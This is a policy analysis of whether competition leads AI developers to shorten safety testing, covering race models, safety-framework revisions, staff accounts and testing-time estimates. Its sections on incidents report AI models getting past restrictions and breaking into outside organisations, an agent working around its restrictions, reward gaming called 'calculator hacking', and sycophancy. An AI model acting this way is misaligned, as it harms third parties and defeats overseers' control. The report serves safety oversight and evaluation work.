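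OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more gradually. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. METR dates its evaluation 26 June, 13 days before the public launch. OpenAI therefore had some time to respond to the findings, though its partners were already using the model. The length of the testing window depends on whether partner access or the public launch counts as the release.

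A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, and even a long test just before public release comes too late to prevent that. In 2026, OpenAI models got past restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this incident to argue that evaluators should examine how developers use and control models internally.

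### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, much as employees do. Bank and nuclear inspectors already work on site. An evaluator who stays at the company could follow a model through training instead of waiting for a testing window.

The first two assessments were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

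Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous access, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They want evaluators to keep editorial control of these reports and developers to be able to redact only sensitive information. After the first two assessments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access too.

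These arrangements could make up for short testing windows, because evaluators who already know the company's systems need less time to prepare for each new model. But they don't guarantee more testing before a release. Charnock and colleagues consider three areas most urgent: how companies monitor their internal agents, how they limit what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend. An evaluator could work on these all year and still have only a few days to test whether a new model can help someone make a weapon.

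Embedded evaluators could also provide the missing evidence on testing time. For every release, including those that drew no complaints, they could publish when testing began, when the developer had the results, and when the model was released, along with the staff time and computing power used for testing. These records would show whether testing is shrinking and, if so, by which of these measures.

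## Do AI developers cut safety testing because of competitors?

AI developers may cut safety testing because of competitors, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they do. Developers' written rules let a rival's behaviour affect their own safety measures, and well-placed staff say their companies move too fast. But these staff mostly describe a general hurry or the pursuit of profit, rather than a test that managers dropped because a competitor was about to launch. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work or held models back for safety reasons, which suggests that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns.

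This question is mainly about link 1 of the causal chain, from rivalry to earlier release dates. It is also about motive, because a company can shorten its testing for reasons unrelated to rivals.

### A model of a race to build AI

Much of the theory goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

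Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their "enmity" towards the rival. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, while losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. The cost is a higher chance of disaster, but the team causes that disaster only if it finishes first, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* equal teams. The gain and the cost balance when:

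*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*

safety = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Teams are less cautious when they have more rivals. In a crowded race, each team will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins with an unsafe AI, while a small cut in safety still gives it the same advantage.

The result changes if teams know more. This table gives the chance of disaster for *e* = 0.5, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more compared with cutting precautions.

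| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

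Information about rivals can also increase risk, because a leading team that sees a close competitor has a reason to cut precautions. Later work disagrees about how often this happens. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), publicly revealing teams' abilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, one team wins everything, precautions always slow a team down, and each team chooses its safety level once. AI companies sell competing systems at the same time, release new ones every few months, and can lose customers if a system is faulty. The model therefore fits a race for a decisive, permanent advantage better than a decision about whether to launch an AI system in March or May.

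### Would a company wait if its rival waited?

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a different situation, in which companies earn profits as they go and a disaster would hurt all of them. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two companies earn 10 each if both wait. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both race, they earn 8 each. A disaster costs each company 100 and can happen only if at least one races. When the risk is low, the chance of disaster is 1% if one company races and 2% if both do. When the risk is high, the chances are 5% and 6%.

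| | Expected result if the rival waits | Expected result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Race: 13, wait: 10 | Race: 6, wait: 3 |
| High risk | Race: 9, wait: 10 | Race: 2, wait: −1 |

Each company races if the risk is low, whatever the other does. If the risk is high, it waits only if it trusts the other to wait, so the same two companies could end up in a race or a pause, depending on what each believes about the other.

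That trust depends on companies being able to check what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies that can't properly observe when a rival has stopped end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the other to stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh in which endless racing is sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden abilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. It also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which could leave less for testing.

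*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. In its model, a mutual pause on superintelligence is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage and when neither side is sure the technology is possible.

These models make it plausible that competition reduces caution, but they also include conditions under which it doesn't. We need evidence from AI companies to know which conditions apply to them.

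### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests how people behave in such a race. Each round, paired players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

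The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

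The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the researchers accounted for players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply that being ahead slightly increased the odds of choosing it again.

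Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether having one makes people less careful. The tile game described earlier, in which some students played alone, is better evidence on that point. This experiment does give a reason to think carelessness may spread from one competitor to another.

### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they'll do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, has a clause about competitors. It applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards, meaning measures such as refusals and monitoring that limit misuse. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of ability, but only if it:

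- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI included the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", so it recognised the danger at the time.

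There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, while a rival's block 60%. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so lowering OpenAI's figure to 90% might add little to the total risk. But if every company reasons like this, each could lower its safeguards towards the level of the least careful one, and lower them again if that level falls. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

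The clause doesn't let OpenAI skip tests, because the same framework requires automated tests before deployment for every model it covers, whatever rivals have released. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI was prepared to let competitors affect its safeguards, but weak evidence that they affect its testing.

The same revision did remove one subject, persuasion, from the required tests, but for a different stated reason. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In the framework, OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, and that the company will keep studying it and handle it through other policies.

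OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Anthropic's 2026 revision and other quiet changes

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two texts commitment by commitment. Of 60 significant changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document, and four strengthened them. Anthropic also added 26 new commitments.

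Anthropic published a long explanation of why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, the promises that bind it whatever other companies do. The change is directly relevant to the argument about competition because it gives Anthropic more freedom to respond to rivals, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has since cut any particular test.

Zhu also found 27 changes that the account did not mention even in general terms, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

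Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Where the developer had published an account of the revision, it did not identify the specific change and its direction in 64% of cases. This was true for 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements.

Some of the lost commitments concerned testing. In an earlier version, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version left outside testing largely to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this in its list of 12 changes. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but one that had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example was replaced with one that had no number.

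The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, weakenings make up about 48% of all changes. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. Two other models that coded a sample also found mostly weakenings.

Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the data wouldn't support one, because it also counts as a weakening when a company learns that a test is useless and stops requiring it. Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether revisions follow safety findings or competitive events. That would require comparing the date and content of each change with what the company had just learned and what its rivals had just done.

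Written commitments also don't show what a company actually does. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries like aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, partly because developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A developer with such a framework could cut a test without breaking its commitments, or test far more than it had promised.

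### What staff say

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years there. Robinson had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*, which argues that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

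Robinson oversaw 12 safety reports at OpenAI and was in a good position to see whether testers had enough time. Robinson's account is therefore strong evidence of hurry, but weaker evidence that competitors caused it. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. A culture of hurry could have come from competition, but also from investors, ambitious managers or years of successful launches.

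Earlier resignations also leave it unclear whether competitors were the cause. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, he complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. A company could have that commercial motive without a rival. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he left that it was hard to "truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving.

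*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety.

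The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills found only one or two unhappy people. But the sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many worked on testing or saw decisions about release dates. A fear that executives will put profits first is also a prediction, so it doesn't show that they have already done so.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility starts in training and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Both companies have an interest in appearing careful, so these replies are weak evidence unless the companies' actions support them.

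All these witnesses chose to speak out. An anonymous survey of everyone who tests models would also reach those who didn't. Respondents could report whether anyone had shortened a planned test, what reason they were given, and whether a competitor was mentioned.

### Pauses, delays and withheld models

Some of the companies' actions support their replies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems during internal testing. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek reported that the company also halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards.

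OpenAI told Fortune that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident alone. It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its framework committed it to pause development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold. If the commitment affected OpenAI's decision, a rule written beforehand helped the company slow down despite its rivals.

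However, the pause was only a targeted slowdown, not a freeze on development, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra only about two weeks after announcing the pause. The extra safeguards may have been enough by then, or OpenAI may have considered a longer delay too costly. We can't tell which from the length of the pause, but it does show that OpenAI was willing to accept some delay.

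The News International reports that OpenAI cancelled a model because testing found safety problems. If the report is correct, this case is more relevant than the pause, because a test result stopped a release. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to allow more time for security. It is hard to judge how much the company gave up without knowing how long the delay was.

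Mills reports that both companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a developer releases whatever it has before a rival can.

But a company that withholds a model can keep racing by using it to write code and run experiments for the next one. It loses sales but not necessarily its lead in research. If companies compete mainly through internal research, link 1 would look different, because the important date would be when staff start using a model rather than when it is released to the public. Delaying training is better evidence of restraint than withholding a finished model, because it also slows the research.

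### Rivals who ask for a slower pace

Leaders of competing companies also called for slower development in 2026. In an essay that Sam Altman promoted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and that he wanted outside auditors and governments to enforce frameworks like OpenAI's. Pachocki had also signed a July letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

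In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would apply to internal research, so it wouldn't set a minimum testing time before public release, but testers could use the time to study the model.

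These calls suggest that executives see the danger and would accept some limits, which is evidence against the idea that they care only about winning. But executives who could easily slow down alone would have less need to ask for rules that bind everyone. Their requests are what we would expect from companies in the high-risk row of the earlier example, which want to wait only if their rivals do. Executives may also favor rules that are expensive to follow because these could protect established companies from new ones.

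The calls are therefore modest evidence that competition makes companies go faster than their leaders would like. They don't show that competition has shortened safety tests, because a company could train models too quickly and still test each one thoroughly.

### Other reasons to test less

Competition is only one possible reason for a company to do less testing before release. Pressure can also come from an organisation's own promises, as it did with NASA's shuttle. For an AI company, these might be revenue targets or delivery dates. The employees who told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety could be describing this kind of pressure.

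A company may also believe that it learns more from releasing a model than from testing it. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. This can make sense when problems are small and easy to reverse, since millions of users will find faults that a few testers would miss. Robinson argues that it no longer makes sense for advanced systems, and that these need safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. Whether or not Robinson is right, a company could deliberately adopt a policy of testing less before release even if it had no competitors.

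Developers may also cut slower safety tests because they trust automated ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model goes through automated tests first. If the scores stay below set levels, OpenAI's safety advisers can decide that no further action is needed. If they want more evidence, they can ask for slower work, such as tests by human experts or laboratory studies. Skipping that work could save months and miss little if the automated tests are reliable, but if they aren't, the company may miss risks while sincerely believing that the slower tests were unnecessary.

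Pachocki also gives the need to build defensive systems as a reason for training models quickly. This is partly a response to competition, because some of the threats would come from other people's AI. But the aim is protection, which a company could pursue while testing each model carefully.

Internal records could help separate the main explanations:

| Reason for less testing | What the records would show |
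|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Managers move the release forward soon after news about the rival, and shorten the tests to fit |
| Commercial targets | The date follows a sales plan or a promise to investors, whether or not a rival is about to launch |
| Learning from release | The company plans shorter tests from the start, and pays for more monitoring after release |
| Confidence in automated tests | Staff compare the automated results with slower tests before dropping the slower ones |

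More than one reason could apply to the same release. A sales target may be ambitious because a competitor is taking customers, and managers may trust an automated test more readily when it saves time they need. The most useful evidence would come from launches that surprised other companies. If a developer changed a fixed release date and test plan within days of a rival's unexpected launch, competition would be the most likely explanation. If it kept to its plan after several such launches, that would be good evidence against link 1, at least for that company.

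## Do findings from other fields carry over to AI safety testing?

The evidence on how pressure affects people's judgement (link 3 of the causal chain) probably applies to AI testers, because they work to dates that managers set. The evidence on links 4 and 5 is harder to apply, because software runs many of the tests, companies can often correct a model after release, and some of the danger arises before release.

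### What AI testing shares with other work under pressure

On link 1, AI companies most resemble the biologists racing to publish protein structures, because they keep their progress secret and have reason to fear that a rival will launch first. But an AI company that launches a month late can still sell its model, so the reward for rushing may be smaller than in science.

For link 2, the closest comparison is a traditional software project, because delays in training can use up the time set aside for testing. However, unlike the team behind a Mars mission, an AI company can postpone a launch by two weeks.

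On link 3, AI testing resembles the other fields in that output is easier to see than quality, which made shortcuts tempting there. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that test scores had generally looked good and that a small group of trial users had liked the update. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' response. This is evidence that visible numbers can outweigh testers' doubts, but OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, so it isn't evidence that schedule pressure was the cause.

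Some of the harm also affects outsiders, or occurs only after the developer has benefited from the launch. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the models that broke into its systems.

### Automated tests and missing standards

The laboratory experiments on hurried decisions apply to the people who choose the test questions, read the strange answers and decide whether a result should delay the launch. They have little bearing on the running of the tests, because a computer that runs 10,000 questions doesn't get tired or start guessing near a deadline.

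AI developers also lack an agreed standard for adequate testing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they will manage risks and to follow that plan, but set no minimum standard for it. The EU's voluntary code is more specific, with a guideline of 20 working days for most evaluations. Without a standard, testers struggle to prove that they had too little time, and a company can shorten its tests without breaking a rule. Researchers can't easily count safety shortcuts either, because people disagree about which steps were necessary.

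Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such arguments cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

### How much does lost testing time matter?

Link 4 depends on whether the missing tests would have found anything. In a simple model, testers find a particular flaw at an average rate of *λ* per week, with the same chance every week. After *t* weeks:

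chance of having found the flaw = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

The table applies this to three flaws. Some of OpenAI's testers had about 26 weeks with GPT-4, while METR had one week with GPT-4.5.

| Flaw | One week | Four weeks | 26 weeks | One week with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find (*λ* = 1) | 63% | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Harder (*λ* = 0.1) | 10% | 33% | 93% | 63% |
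| Very hard (*λ* = 0.01) | 1% | 4% | 23% | 10% |

Cutting the testing time from 26 weeks to one lowers the chance of finding the middle flaw more than it does for the other two. Testers will often find the easy one within a week anyway, and they will probably miss the very hard one even with 26 weeks.

One week of testing at ten times the usual effort is as likely to find the middle flaw as ten ordinary weeks, and matching 26 ordinary weeks in one week would take 26 times the effort. This assumes the testers never repeat each other's work. If duplication wastes half their effort, the chance of finding the flaw in the week of tenfold effort falls from 63% to 39%.

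*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes a related result about the flaws that remain. Testers have probably removed the ones that cause frequent failures, and the rarest cause little trouble. The worst are in between, at *λ* = 1 ÷ *t*, and on average each adds failures at this rate:

highest expected failure rate from one flaw = 1 ÷ (e × *t*)

That is one failure every 2.7 weeks after a week of testing, and one every 71 weeks after 26 weeks of testing. The result depends on people using the product as the testers did and on every repair working. Neither is a safe assumption for AI models, which may have millions of users, some of whom try to defeat the safeguards.

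### When extra effort cannot replace calendar time

More testers or computers can make up for lost weeks if the work divides into independent pieces. They can't if something else has to happen before anyone can start looking. If preparation takes *d* weeks, the chance of finding the flaw is zero until then, and afterwards it is:

1 − e^(−*λ*(*t* − *d*))

If testers need three weeks to prepare and *λ* is 0.1, they will find nothing in a one-week window, however many people the company hires. In a four-week window, they have a 10% chance of finding something, or 63% with ten times the effort.

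Expert studies can take time, because a developer who wants to learn whether a model helps people with laboratory work has to recruit them and wait while they do it. New tests also take time, because somebody has to notice an odd behaviour, design a test for it and check that the test works.

Long trials of AI agents are the clearest example of testing that more computers can't speed up. A thousand computers can run a thousand two-week trials at once, but the results still take two weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work for days or weeks. During limited use by staff, it showed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to publish a result, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures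 and restored limited access with closer monitoring. Repeating the old, shorter tests for another six months would probably not have revealed these failures.

### When do people find flaws?

There seems to be no public dataset showing when people found each flaw in an AI model, but data on ordinary software can serve as a rough substitute. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, studied the core of the Linux operating system, whose developers usually record which earlier change a fix corrects. Some fixes later needed corrections of their own. Of the corrections made within three years of the original fix, about 29% came in the first 30 days, 49% in the first 90 days and 76% in the first year.

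The corrections accumulated with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of time brought roughly the same number of new ones. This would happen if flaws differed enormously in how hard they are to find, like the three in the table. If AI models have a similar mixture, extending a test from one week to four would reveal about as many new flaws as extending it from four weeks to 16. Testers would find flaws fastest in the first weeks, but they would never reach a point where they had found everything.

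Better tools can also expose flaws that years of scrutiny have missed. In the third quarter of 2026, Linux code more than six months old needed fixes at about three times its earlier rate, after Beale adjusted for improved record-keeping. About 30% of those fixes were labeled as AI-assisted. A new testing method may therefore help more than several extra weeks of testing with an old one.

The time testers need can change quickly between AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its team found them in every system it tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold. If the average time went from one week to 40, a four-week test would have a 98% chance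 of finding a jailbreak in the first model and a 10% chance in the second. The increase is partly good news, since attackers would also need more time.

Other flaws become visible only when many people use a model. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of revealing this, but a billion requests from users would produce about 1,000 cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to as many as 1,000 times the number of requests they tested.

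Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed users' past conversations and had a new model write the next response (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Used before GPT-5.1's release, it would also have caught "calculator hacking", a new way in which that model gamed its training rewards.

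The forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. The method is useful for doing more testing in less time, but it replays single responses and would miss much of what an agent does over several days.

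Sometimes a company already has the evidence but hasn't looked at it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three outside organisations during tests. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Nobody had read the records closely before then, and a longer testing window doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

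### Do developers learn more by releasing early?

OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*).

The sycophantic update is a good example of quick correction. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. No test in OpenAI's release process had measured sycophancy, so running the same tests for more weeks might not have helped.

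Gans (2024) argues on economic grounds that if regulators learn about AI's harms mainly by watching people use it, faster adoption generally reveals those harms sooner, so that people can respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* notes that this case for faster adoption is weaker when adoption is irreversible, because people may discover the harms too late to respond.

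Suppose launching a model ten weeks early is worth $50 million to its users. If the model has a flaw that costs them $1 million a week and they notice it within a week, the early launch is clearly worthwhile. If it instead has a flaw with a 1% chance of letting someone cause $10 billion of damage before the company repairs it, the expected loss is $100 million, twice the benefit, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the damage.

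Users also help only with flaws they notice and want to report. Many will complain about a chatbot that flatters them, but somebody who gets help with a weapon will keep quiet. If a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't withdraw the copies that other people have saved.

The argument for learning from release is therefore strong for frequent, visible and reversible faults, but weak for the rare, severe dangers that safety testers worry about most. A company can get some of the benefit with less risk by first releasing to a small group of users, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but a small group is likely to miss rare flaws.

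### Risks before release

A model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face breach showed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with products such as medical devices. Testing before sale makes sense when most of the danger comes from customers' use, but somebody could steal a powerful AI model, or an employee could misuse it, before any customer has access.

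Delaney and colleagues report that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Such models often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. Outsiders rarely see what goes wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the company therefore escapes the public scrutiny that often leads to improvements.

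Safety tests can create danger because testers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. Anthropic had switched off safeguards in the tests that led to its three break-ins, and says its usual safeguards would have blocked the break-ins. A longer test of this kind also prolongs the risk unless the company contains the model properly. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models internally. If so, even a long testing period could leave the riskiest use untested.

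*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on AI policy, argues that delaying release can increase overall risk if the company keeps using the model to build a stronger one, because the company moves further ahead while the public has less chance to understand what AI can do. The author accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the overall balance. This is a good objection to longer testing that only postpones public release, but it doesn't apply to testing a model before staff begin to use it widely.

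Finding a warning sign also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw some of the models' unauthorised activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

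After the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before *Challenger*'s launch it was on the engineers who wanted to stop.
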